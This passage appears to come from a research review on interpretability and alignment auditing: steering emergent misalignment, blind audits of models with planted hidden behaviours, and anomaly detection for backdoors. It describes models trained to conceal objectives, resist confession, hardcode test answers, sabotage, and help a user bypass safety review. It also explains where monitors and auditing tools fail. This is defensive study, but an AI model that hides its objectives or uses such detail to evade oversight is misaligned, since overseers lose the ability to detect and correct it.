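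In one experiment, the researchers used 35 pairs of answers from a model trained on inaccurate health information. They steered with each of the 100 highest-scoring latents and each of the 100 latents whose activation differed most from an aligned model. More of the highest-scoring latents changed the amount of misalignment, and their average effect was larger. A second experiment found a similar result with 148 pairs from a model that sometimes validated a user's beliefs when it should not have.

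The same latent ranked first in both experiments. Adding its direction to a well-behaved model increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature because the texts that activate it most strongly are emotionally charged political arguments, and the steered answers are aggressive and inflammatory. The steering results are good evidence that the latent affects both behaviours, but it is a doubtful target for suppression because training against it might also make the model worse at summarising a heated political debate.

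Attribution can work on behaviour that was already present in an earlier version of the model, which a comparison of the two versions would miss. But somebody has to label the answers good or bad first, so the method is better suited to the stage after discovery, when a search or a user complaint has produced a few dozen bad answers and developers want to know which directions contribute to them. Thirty-five pairs is far fewer than the harmfulness probes used, although selecting a candidate latent is a different task from fitting a probe.

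### What fine-tuning took away

Ranking latents by largest rise puts those that weakened at the bottom. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, from December 2025, applies the same method to the 1,000 latents that fell most. This time the researchers added each latent's direction to the misaligned models to test whether restoring it would reverse the misalignment.

Adding several of these latents reduced misalignment, and the best was #−1, the one whose activation had fallen furthest. Adding it brought both misalignment and incoherent answers below 1% in every fine-tuned model. Every other latent that reduced misalignment also made the answers less coherent. The web texts that activate #−1 most strongly are plain instructions and explanations. In conversations, it is most active at the end of the marker that opens the model's turn. OpenAI calls it the "assistant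 persona" latent.

The fallen latents also differ from the toxic persona in their effect on the original model. Adding the toxic persona causes misalignment, and subtracting it reduces it. Adding many of the best fallen latents to a fine-tuned model reduces misalignment, but subtracting them from the original model does little harm. OpenAI interprets this to mean that some latents cause the misbehaviour and others protect against it.

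The difference affects the choice of remedy. Suppose the toxic and assistant latents have average strengths of 0 and 4 in the original model, and 3 and 1 after fine-tuning. Subtracting the toxic latent returns its strength to 0 but leaves the assistant latent at 1, well below its original strength. Training that only penalises what rose has the same limitation, because its objective doesn't require the model to recover what it lost. This may be why the Llama model without refusal directions still hardly ever refused after training against harmfulness probes.

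It is uncertain how much better restoration works. Wang and colleagues note that they selected the fallen latents for their ability to repair misaligned models, but the risen ones for their ability to misalign a good model. Comparing how well the two groups repair misaligned models therefore favours the fallen latents.

Ordinary fine-tuning can also repair this behaviour. Wang and colleagues took the model trained on insecure code and trained it further on secure code. Its misalignment score fell from 17.7% to 0.1% in 35 steps of four examples each. (The paper gives the total as 120 examples, although 35 steps of four would be 140.) Training it on correct health advice instead, which is unrelated to the original fault, lowered the score to 0.5%. The repair was incomplete. Some behaviours on the broader tests had not returned to their original level after 180 steps, and the model repaired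 with health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Even so, a developer could use this method without a direction or a description of the misalignment. Wang and colleagues do not expect every misaligned behaviour to disappear so easily.

### Four open models and the text behind their features

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search on four open Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They compared each misaligned model with one fine-tuned on good answers in the same field. A latent whose activation rises only because the training was about medicine, for example, rises in both models, so the comparison cancels it out. The misaligned models gave misaligned answers 17–35% of the time, and the comparison models at most 0.4%.

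The researchers examined the 200 latents that had risen most and the 200 that had fallen most in each field. Most had no obvious connection to misalignment and concerned things like prompt format. The rest had similar themes across the four models. Latents for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play had risen, and those for refusals, safety advice and the assistant's identity had fallen. The researchers picked out 126 latents by hand from their descriptions. Steering with 25 of them caused misalignment in a well-behaved model. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with a latent for prompts that ask the model to be "evil" or "uncensored" produced a misalignment rate of 62%, compared with 35% from fine-tuning the same model.

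How much a latent rose did not predict how strongly it affected behaviour. This is a serious problem for any procedure that trains against the top few latents in a ranking. The researchers also steered three of the models with latents chosen at random from the same top 200, at several strengths. The highest misalignment rates reached without too much incoherence averaged 0.2% or less for these random latents, against 2.2–4.6% for the hand-picked ones. Reading the descriptions clearly helped in choosing latents, but the readers knew what they were looking for. OpenAI's team used its knowledge of misalignment to grade steered answers, whereas Vetter and colleagues also used theirs before steering, to choose the latents.

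Their repairs support the finding about lost features. In the Llama model trained on bad medical advice, restoring a latent for the assistant's role reduced misalignment from 22.9% to 1.7%. In Gemma 2, restoring a latent for polite expressions of uncertainty reduced it from 27.5% to 1.3%. Subtracting a latent that had risen also worked sometimes, but subtracting the latents that caused the most misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 failed to repair the misaligned models across all the fields. As with Delta-Crosscoder, directions that could cause the behaviour were not always effective for removing it, so developers have to test removal separately.

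Vetter and colleagues then looked for the origin of these latents. They ran a million web documents through the models and ranked the documents by how strongly they activated each of 23 latents that cause misalignment. The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces. The models' developers have not published their pretraining data, so the study used an open collection of web documents instead. The rankings therefore show what kind of text activates a latent, but not which training documents created it.

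Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably produce emergent misalignment. The highest rate was 4.6%, reached after the researchers cleaned up the text and added matching prompts, and 32% of that model's answers were incoherent. Fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that GPT-4o-mini wrote using the same documents as inspiration produced rates of up to 10.8%, with only 5% of answers incoherent. Pairs inspired by random documents had a weaker effect. The subject matter therefore contributes, but so does either the question-and-answer format or the style of machine-written text, and the experiment does not separate those two. A developer who filters out whatever activates a harmful latent may discard a lot of villain fiction and still miss the data that causes the misalignment.

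### Does one direction cover every case?

If all emergently misaligned models shared an activation direction, developers could use labels to find it once, then recognise new cases without labels. Soligo and colleagues reported evidence of a shared direction in 2025. Wang and colleagues describe the method as subtracting a misaligned model's average activation on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones. Adding the resulting direction to a well-behaved model made it misaligned, and removing it from several models fine-tuned on different data made them more aligned.

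*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) finds that the similarity depends on the training data. In the open model Olmo 3.1 32B, the directions from bad medical advice and risky financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77. The directions from bad medical advice and insecure code were nearly perpendicular, with a similarity of −0.04. Format accounts for part of this difference. In a Qwen model, when the researchers rewrote the medical advice as code, the resulting direction had a similarity of only 0.46 to the original.

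They also tested whether a direction found in one model would work in another. The Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction reduced this to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction instead raised it to 15.3%. This was one test on one model, without a random direction as a control, so some of the increase may come from removing any direction at all. Still, the result is a clear reason to test a direction from one case before using it as a remedy in another.

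Li and colleagues offer a simpler account of where misalignment appears. They used the model's activations before fine-tuning to measure the distance between each of 822 user prompts and the fine-tuning data. The closer a prompt was to the data, the more evil the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and how evil the answer was averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data. The 822 prompts had already been filtered for whether they could lead to an evil answer, but the relation was about as strong on unfiltered prompts in a test with four models trained on insecure code. Developers who do not know which prompts will bring out a behaviour could calculate the distances before seeing any misbehaviour and test the nearest prompts first, though somebody would still have to recognise a bad answer.

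The near-zero similarity does not necessarily contradict Wang and colleagues' finding that latent #10 became more active in all their misaligned models, including the one trained on insecure code. An average difference between good and bad answers includes everything that distinguishes them, such as style and subject matter, so two models could share one harmful component while their overall directions differ. The studies also used different models, and among Wang and colleagues' models, the one trained on insecure code had the most unusual pattern of active latents.

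In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. For each resulting model, they identified the five attention heads (the parts of a layer that carry information from one token to another) that moved the activations furthest in the misaligned direction. Three of the five were the same in all three models. When they replaced the outputs of a model's five heads with those from the original Qwen model, misaligned answers fell from 39% to 23% for medicine, from 51% to 13% for finance and from 42% to 11% for sports. Replacing random heads in the same layers had little effect. The test used only nine prompts. All three datasets consist of advice, so the results don't show whether a model trained on insecure code would use the same heads.

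Nadaf found a common structure that does include code, using a model that had not yet been made misaligned. He ran Qwen2.5-14B on the same answers twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that described the speaker as cautious, and recorded how the activations differed. Because the answers were identical, the differences reflect the description of the speaker. He reduced the differences in each of four fields to four directions, and the four fields' sets of directions overlapped far more than random sets would. Adding the shared directions to the original model made up to 45% of its answers misaligned. Keeping them out of the activations during fine-tuning prevented misalignment, but it also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the data.

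This approach needs only two descriptions of a character, which are much easier to supply than labelled examples of misbehaviour. But Nadaf chose to contrast recklessness with caution when the misalignment was already well known. A developer facing an unfamiliar behaviour would have to guess the right contrast or try many.

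## Blind audits of models with hidden behaviours

The researchers who traced emergent misalignment to particular latents already knew how their models misbehaved. In an auditing game, one group trains a behaviour into a model, and investigators try to identify it without being told what it is. The investigators are much like a developer with an unknown problem, except that someone else knows the answer and can grade their guesses.

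### The hidden-objective game

The best-known auditing game comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025). *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta et al., 2025) describes how the model used in that game was made and repeats the process on an open model.

The researchers first trained the model on made-up documents about 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to recipes that contain chocolate, answers that end with a film recommendation, and reminders to vote. They then used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to teach it to write the answers such a reward model would favour. Finally, they trained it to resist attempts to make it reveal this objective. Hiding the objective also fits with pursuing it, because one of the supposed errors is giving very low scores to any answer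 that blames a model's behaviour on flaws in its training.

In both versions, the researchers kept five of the errors out of the later training stages, so the model could learn about them only from the documents. After preference training, the replicated model also exploited these five more, which suggests that it had learned something more general than a list of habits. An auditor who reported only the chocolate would have found an effect of the objective without identifying the objective itself.

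Four teams of people investigated the original model, and three identified the objective. Inspecting active SAE latents was one technique that worked. Unusual ways of sampling text also gave clues. When Marks and colleagues had the model write the user's next message instead of its own, 1.2% of samples revealed something about the reward-model errors. When they had it continue a text that described "the assistant" in the third person, 11.4% did, so a few dozen such samples would probably have included several clues.

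It is hard to say how much the SAEs contributed by themselves. Their training data had included the made-up documents, an advantage that auditors of a real model might lack. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) gives some further evidence from audits in which a language-model agent replaces the human teams. The agent can chat with the model, search its training data by meaning, and use interpretability tools. Anthropic found that both the interpretability tools and the data search were key to winning. In one run, the agent used an interpretability tool to hypothesise that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by chatting with the model.

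A single agent solved the game in 13% of runs under realistic conditions. It tended to fixate on its first hypotheses, and combining the findings of many parallel agents raised the rate to 42%. Anthropic developed the agents on the same game, so the rates may be lower on a new game. The behaviour was planted through training documents that described the supposed errors in plain words, which also made the data search easier. The data behind OpenAI's goblins contained goblins but did not explain why the model would come to favour them.

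The replication used Llama 3.3 70B and replaced reinforcement learning with direct preference optimisation. This model was harder to question, and both sampling techniques almost entirely failed after the last stage of training. Sheshadri and colleagues then tried an SAE made for the original Llama, which had never processed the documents. They summed each latent's activation at the start of the model's turn across all the prompts in their preference data, and examined the 20 latents with the highest totals. One of these latents was active where the model added a country's population in brackets, wrote needless decimals or recommended a film, and also on the documents about reward-model errors.

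This latent is an interesting candidate direction because it connects habits that look unrelated. It would still be a poor target for training, because in the original Llama it is active mostly on technical and scientific text, including chemistry, and training against it could damage the model's answers on those subjects. The researchers also knew the habits in advance and chose prompts to bring them out. They did not run an auditing game, and they say they are unsure whether the latent would have led a team to the objective.

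### AuditBench

A single model cannot show which tools work in general, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, covering 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, self-promotion and steering users towards emotional attachment, appear in many conversations. Others appear only in particular contexts. For example, one model gives only positive feedback when users say they work at Anthropic, another favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third fakes solutions to impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the tests.

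The researchers used two methods to train each behaviour into a model. In transcript distillation, they trained the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. In synthetic document fine-tuning, they trained it on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which a model called PRISM-4 showed the behaviour, then told the trained model in a system prompt that it was PRISM-4.

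Many of the resulting models admitted to the behaviour when questioned, so the researchers trained them not to confess. They collected confessions and had a language model rewrite those answers without the confessions. The weaker of the two training methods, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), uses only the rewritten answers. The stronger one, Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), also uses the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. Planting each of 14 behaviours in two ways and suppressing confessions in two ways produced the 56 models. All of them still showed their behaviour more strongly than ordinary Llama did.

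The auditor is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It writes up to 25,000 tokens while investigating, then makes ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run succeeds if a judge model finds that any guess describes that behaviour. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools, so every overall rate below comes from 896 runs.

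| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations by Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |

Prefilling lets the agent choose the opening words of the model's answer. User sampling makes the model write the user's message, and text completion makes it continue a text without chat formatting. In the scaffolded versions, another language model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs at once, and the agent receives all the results. The versions with and without scaffolding use the same sampling techniques, so the improvement of 17 to 23 points comes from the scaffolding.

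Five tools use the model's internals. Two steer the model, one towards honesty and the other towards the state it is in when a prefill makes it confess. The SAE tool lists the latents active on 50 general questions. The logit lens decodes activations from an intermediate layer into tokens as if they came from the last layer. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

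On document-trained models with the weaker adversarial training, these white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. Steering towards honesty did 11 points worse than chat alone on these models, while the other four tools averaged about 51%. On transcript-trained models with the same adversarial training, the success rate was about 34% with or without white-box tools. Activation oracles and steering with the prefill vector were the best of the five, and SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of model.

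The models trained with KTO were harder to audit. White-box tools made the agent worse on average, by 3.5 points on the document-trained models and 3.8 on the transcript-trained ones. On the transcript-trained models, nine of the 12 added tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points. Scaffolded text completion still succeeded in 82.6% of runs on the document-trained KTO models, compared with 86.6% on the SFT versions. A model trained on documents tends to write similar documents when it continues a text, and neither kind of adversarial training did much to prevent this. The tool's overall lead is therefore partly a result of how the researchers planted the behaviours.

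White-box tools helped in some cases. One document-trained model argues against AI regulation, but only when specific legislation comes up. With chat alone, the agent identified this behaviour in one of 16 runs. With the SAE tool, it saw latents for AI governance and criticism of government, asked about AI policy and succeeded in eight runs. It succeeded in 14 with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two scaffolded tools. The SAE result is somewhat favourable to the tool, because this model was one of 12 the researchers used to develop and tune the tools.

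No white-box tool helped with the model that flatters Anthropic's staff. The tools that read activations used fixed general questions, which probably did not activate the behaviour. Scaffolded user sampling found the flattery in 15 of 16 runs on one SFT version and 14 of 16 on the other, because the model often invented messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic.

### When evidence does not lead to an answer

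Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent. In one test, they gave a language model all of a tool's output in a single prompt and asked for ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. In another, a judge who knew the behaviour decided whether each piece of output pointed to it. Some tools that did well on these tests did not improve the agent's success rate. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

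Agents often underuse good tools or use them badly. In two thirds of runs where text completion was available, the agent never used it. With ordinary text completion, the agent succeeded in only about 15% of runs on behaviours that the scaffolded version found reliably in document-trained models. When prefilling, it often supplied opening words that the model would have written anyway.

A tool can also distract the agent using it. Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern sabotage and other high-stakes misconduct. Agents that read its summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents that did not, and half of those that read them used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Steering towards honesty often made models confess to misbehaviour they did not have, and the agent then investigated the false confessions. These confessions are the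 more worrying failure for probe-guided training, because they show that steering along a direction named for honesty can produce convincing but false evidence.

Agents can see good evidence and still form the wrong hypothesis. On the model that hardcodes test answers, the SAE tool showed latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code. Petri's summaries of a model that becomes increasingly peppy described its growing enthusiasm directly, yet agents called it sycophancy. Once somebody has thought of a behaviour, checking it against the evidence is fairly easy, which is why the tools can score well with a judge who knows the answer.

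The researchers suggest that a more capable agent might close some of this gap. It would probably use tools more often and be harder to distract. The results are therefore better evidence of how much the tools helped this agent than of how much they could help.

### A name in place of a direction

AuditBench does not test model diffing, the approach this question most depends on, because none of its 13 tool sets gives the agent Llama as it was before the behaviour was planted. The researchers compared three of the KTO models with the original, using text comparison and the Activation Difference Lens, but only to look for side effects. The poor results for SAEs in AuditBench therefore apply to reading one model on general prompts and do not show that comparing SAE latents before and after training would fail.

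The score also depends only on whether the agent's description is correct. An agent could succeed by guessing the behaviour from ordinary chat, without finding a direction. It would fail if it returned a direction with a strong causal effect but described it incorrectly.

Correctly naming a behaviour may still be enough to suppress it. To make its own models, AuditBench used language models to turn a written description of each behaviour into conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed 3,000 situations in which the behaviour should appear or nearly appear, then conversed with a second model that role-played PRISM-4 as if it had the behaviour. A developer could fit a probe to examples made in much the same way, though the probe would still have to work on the model's own answers.

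Another of Anthropic's agents takes a description of a behaviour and writes an evaluation for it. In 88% of runs, the evaluation distinguished a model with the behaviour from one without it. Most failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours. Such evaluations would help an auditor with several guesses find out which is right, and later check whether suppression had worked.

AuditBench includes a small example of this route with an unintended fault. To check the first version of the models, Sheshadri and colleagues had a language model scan 11,060 of the agent's transcripts for strange behaviour other than the planted behaviours. It found that some models continued past the end of their answers and invented the user's reply. A classifier written for this behaviour then found it in 20.3% of the transcripts, almost all of them from KTO models.

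The researchers traced the behaviour to a bug that had put user messages in place of model answers in an average of 11.2% of the KTO training pairs. After they corrected the data and retrained the models, the rate fell from 66.3% to 0.6% in a small test of the worst-affected model. They did this without finding a direction in the activations, but the behaviour was frequent and obvious in the text, and they could correct the cause because they controlled the training data.

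A description of a hidden behaviour is less useful when it is slightly wrong. If an auditor called the peppy model sycophantic, a developer would collect examples of agreement and praise, and training on them might not reduce the model's enthusiasm. Describing the model that favours Anthropic's staff as "too positive" would leave out that this happens only with them, and examples with other users would show no problem.

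AuditBench also does not measure how often an agent reports a hidden behaviour in a model that has none, because every model it tests has one. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller Anthropic experiment that did include benign models. A human working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of the two benign ones. The saboteurs had no training in concealment, and five models are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

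### Behaviour that nobody planted

In all these games, fine-tuning created the behaviour that the auditors had to find. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tests tools on behaviour that models already had. Its system, CHIVE, takes several thousand prompts, mostly from real user conversations, and samples 30 answers to each from a model. A language model reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour. An agent then edits the prompt in different ways, samples new answers and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

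In one case, Gemma 3 27B was asked to explain a script with a function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) gives values from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 answers, Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 or made the same kind of error. When the agent renamed the parameters a and b, the error appeared in one of 30 answers, so the original names had apparently misled the model. In another case, a model helped an employee get around safety review and legal oversight because the system prompt told it to be "direct, honest, and bold".

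The researchers turned these experiments into a prediction task. A separate language model, the predictor, reads the original conversation and a proposed edit, then estimates the probability that the edit will substantially change how often the behaviour occurs. The correct answer is "yes" if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and "no" if it changed the rate by at most 15. Some predictors could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, an SAE or a natural-language autoencoder, which is trained to describe an activation in prose. If these tools reveal why a model behaves as it does, they should improve the predictions.

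The AUROC scores on 1,294 claims about Gemma were:

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two clearly made Gemini's predictions worse. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B. Allowing more tool calls did not help, and neither did having Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings. The result is therefore unlikely to be just another case of an agent using its tools badly.

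The tools did influence the predictions, sometimes for the better. In one case, Gemma misinterpreted a fragment of decompiled code. The autoencoder's descriptions gave the same wrong explanation at every token and didn't mention decompilers, and the predictor correctly concluded that the surrounding decompiler output had not caused the mistake. In another case, Gemma called a tool for the Twitch channel "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from a default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, and the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

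Most outputs mentioned both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but a judge found an explicit statement that the feature caused the behaviour for only three of the 479 claims in which it did. Karvonen and colleagues think this explains the contrast with planted behaviours. Narrow fine-tuning can make a concept active that appears nowhere in the prompt, such as the secret word in a word game, so an auditor can look for what does not belong. This does not work when an ordinary feature of the prompt causes the behaviour, because nothing looks out of place.

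The experiment is weaker evidence about discovery, because the screening model had already found each behaviour and the tools only had to help explain it. The researchers also excluded steering, because intervening on the model would come close to running the experiment that the predictor was supposed to predict. Steering provided the best evidence in the studies of emergent misalignment, so this test leaves out the most useful way to use a direction.

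CHIVE's own first stage may be more relevant to finding unknown behaviours. It works from text alone and does not compare the model with an earlier version, so it can find behaviour that was already present before fine-tuning. But the researchers had to specify in detail what counts as "unexpected". With only a written rubric, the screening model flagged uninteresting behaviours with little variety, and the researchers revised its prompt many times while reading the results. The final version draws on 185 examples. This stage also considers only behaviour that appears in at least 30% of answers to a given prompt, which excludes rare failures.

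The prompt edits could also provide labelled data for fitting probes, though the researchers did not use them this way. An edit that removes a behaviour leaves two sets of answers to almost the same request, one mostly with the behaviour and one mostly without it. A probe fitted to these pairs would be less likely to detect the topic instead of the behaviour. Each complete investigation costs roughly one to two dollars.

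### How training choices change the result of an audit

AuditBench found large differences between models trained in different ways, but these models may also differ in how strongly they show the behaviour, and a stronger behaviour is easier to find with any tool. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by adjusting the training until different versions showed the same behaviour at similar rates. Its three behaviours are harmless: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in conversations about the military.

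They planted each behaviour in small OLMo and Gemma models using seven training methods. Six of these train a finished model on documents, transcripts or preference pairs that teach the behaviour, sometimes mixed with unrelated data. The seventh, which they call integrated training, repeats the preference stage of OLMo's original post-training with examples of the behaviour mixed into the original data. This is closer to how a model might acquire an unwanted behaviour in ordinary training. They could do this because OLMo's developers have published their data.

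The tools then compared each model with its predecessor, an advantage not available in AuditBench. Results still varied widely between versions that showed the behaviour about equally often, and the ranking of the training methods changed with the behaviour, the tool and the base model. Integrated training usually produced one of the two lowest scores for activation oracles and for steering. SAEs gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main results. Activation oracles and the logit lens generally did worse without the predecessor.

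Some of the hardest models to audit came from distillation, in which a clean student model learns from the answers of a teacher that already has the behaviour. Activation oracles identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time in directly trained models and 16.3% of the time in distilled ones. The rate was 6.0% in students whose teacher had learned from preference pairs added after ordinary training. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning data has an unnatural style that leaves traces in the model, and that a student does not inherit these because it sees only its teacher's ordinary answers.

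Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it substantially reduced accuracy in two, increased it in two and left it about the same in four. Minder and colleagues found weaker traces after mixing, perhaps partly because mixing also weakened the planted belief in one of their models. Matching the strength of the behaviour removes this effect. The two studies also used different models and tools.

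Despite these results, a more realistic model can be easier to audit with the logit lens. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 19 of the OLMo models and found that the logit lens showed planted behaviours more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76) and in models that gave better chat answers (0.61). In one pair, both models made false claims about cakes at the same rate, but one had damaged chat ability and repeated itself in ordinary conversation. The logit lens showed fewer relevant tokens for that model than for the undamaged one.

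They propose reducing such damage by averaging the weights of the fine-tuned model with those of the original:

W = (1 − q) × W_original + q × W_fine-tuned.

With q = 0.5, half of each change from fine-tuning is kept, so a weight that moved from 2.0 to 2.6 becomes 2.3. A lower q preserves more of the original model but also weakens the planted behaviour, so the test's builder has to find a value that keeps enough of both. In a new set of medical models with planted biases, such as diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women, an auditing agent's success again varied with how well the models had kept their other abilities. This is a correlation, so the loss of other abilities may only accompany whatever makes a behaviour hard to detect.

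## Detecting unusual activations without examples of the fault

Auditors have to guess which inputs will bring out a hidden fault. Once a model is in use, its developers have real inputs, some of which may trigger the fault. They can use anomaly detection to look for these inputs without knowing what the fault is or having an example of it. They start with trusted inputs, on which the model behaves normally, and fit a statistical description to the model's activations on those inputs. They then flag any later input whose activations fit the description badly.

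### Distance from normal activations

The standard score is the Mahalanobis distance. If the trusted activations have average μ and covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the numbers vary and how they vary together, the distance of a new activation h is

D(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)).

The inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ scales each deviation according to the normal variation in that direction. Suppose each trusted activation consists of two numbers that vary independently, with an average of (0, 0) and variances of 4 and 0.25. For an activation (x, y), the formula becomes √(x²/4 + y²/0.25). The point (2, 0) has a distance of √(4/4) = 1, and the point (0, 2) has a distance of √(4/0.25) = 4. Both points are two units from the average, but a deviation of that size is common in the first number and rare in the second. A detector with a threshold of 3 would flag only (0, 2).

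Developers can set the threshold without any faulty examples, for instance at the distance that 1% of held-out trusted inputs exceed. This fixes the false alarm rate on similar inputs, but developers still won't know how many faults the detector will catch.

### Normal answers with unusual causes

Mechanistic anomaly detection is a more ambitious version of this idea. Paul Christiano (2022), of the Alignment Research Center, first set it out in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. In his example, a model predicts what cameras in a vault will show. It usually predicts that a diamond will stay in view because the diamond will stay in the vault, but it could make the same prediction because a robber is about to tamper with the cameras. The predicted images are the same in both cases, so the theft can't be detected from the output.

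Christiano proposes explaining why a model makes a prediction on trusted inputs, then checking whether the explanation still holds on each new input. The detector should flag inputs that the model handles in a new way, even if they look ordinary, and ignore strange inputs that it handles in the usual way. It could catch harmful behaviour that text-based tools would miss because the model's answers are acceptable.

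Christiano acknowledged that the proposal had no adequate definition of an "explanation". Many experiments have used the statistics of activations instead, but these also change when the subject matter is unusual. Christiano suggested testing on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a trigger, like those of sleeper agents, because researchers know which inputs should be flagged. He expected that recognising a triggered input when it arrives would be much easier than finding the trigger in advance.

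### Tests on quirky models

The research group EleutherAI has tested the idea on "quirky" models, which answer questions on behalf of a named character. If the prompt names Alice, the model answers as well as it can, but if it names Bob, the model uses a faulty rule that is sometimes right. According to EleutherAI's *mad research update*, the first detectors reached an average AUROC of 0.95, but they could have succeeded just by detecting which name the prompt contained.

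In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) made the task harder by using 16 names for each type of character. They fitted the detectors on easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, then tested them on hard questions with the 12 other Alice-like names and 12 Bob-like ones. A good detector had to flag the faulty rule, but not new names or harder questions alone.

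The Mahalanobis distance reached an average AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral 7B and 0.741 on Llama 3.1 8B. The results varied much more between subjects. These are averages over all the detectors:

| Questions about | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Squaring numbers | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.528 |

A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. Llama had learned the faulty behaviour for populations and sentiment, though less strongly than Mistral, so the low scores were not simply due to the fault being absent. EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* concludes that models can develop important anomalous behaviour that these methods do not reliably detect. The group then gave the work a lower priority.

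Changing the detector usually made little difference. One alternative counted the SAE latents active on a test input but never on trusted ones, and its results correlated at 0.99 with those of the Mahalanobis distance. A supervised probe for misconceptions, modelled on MacDiarmid and colleagues' sleeper-agent detector, reached only 0.642 on Mistral, so their near-perfect result did not carry over to misconceptions.

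Detector performance seems to depend on how far apart the average activations are for Alice-like and Bob-like prompts. Johnston and colleagues divided the squared distance between the two averages by the total variance. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Calculating the ratio requires labelled examples of the fault, so developers facing an unknown behaviour could not use it to predict whether their detector would work.

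One result does fit Christiano's proposal. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance did about as well when the faulty rule gave the same answer as Alice (0.828) as when it gave a different one (0.790). The detector could therefore flag a normal answer that the model reached by a faulty method. But it may have responded to the model's representation of Bob-like characters rather than to the use of the rule.

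### Directions from the change in weights

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, look for unusual activations only along directions that fine-tuning is likely to have affected. Their method needs the model's weights from before and after fine-tuning, but not the fine-tuning data. For a weight matrix in each layer, they calculate the change ΔW and split it into parts by singular value decomposition:

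ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with the largest σ first.

When the matrix receives an input a, the first part of the change adds σ₁(v₁·a)u₁ to its output. The vector v₁ determines which inputs are affected, and u₁ is the direction in which the output shifts. Suppose σ₁ = 3, v₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and u₁ = (0, 1). The input (4, −3) gives v₁·a = 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, so this part adds nothing. The input (2, 1) gives v₁·a = 2, so it adds (0, 6). If only a trigger produces inputs like (2, 1), a large shift along u₁ is a sign that the trigger is present.

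The researchers take the top 20 of these output directions from each of two matrices per layer. They run ordinary conversations through the model and record the lowest and highest cosine similarity between each direction and any token's activation. They then flag a later input if any of its tokens has a similarity outside one of these ranges. After flagging an input, they widen the range to include the new value, so the reported detection rates apply to the first appearance of a trigger.

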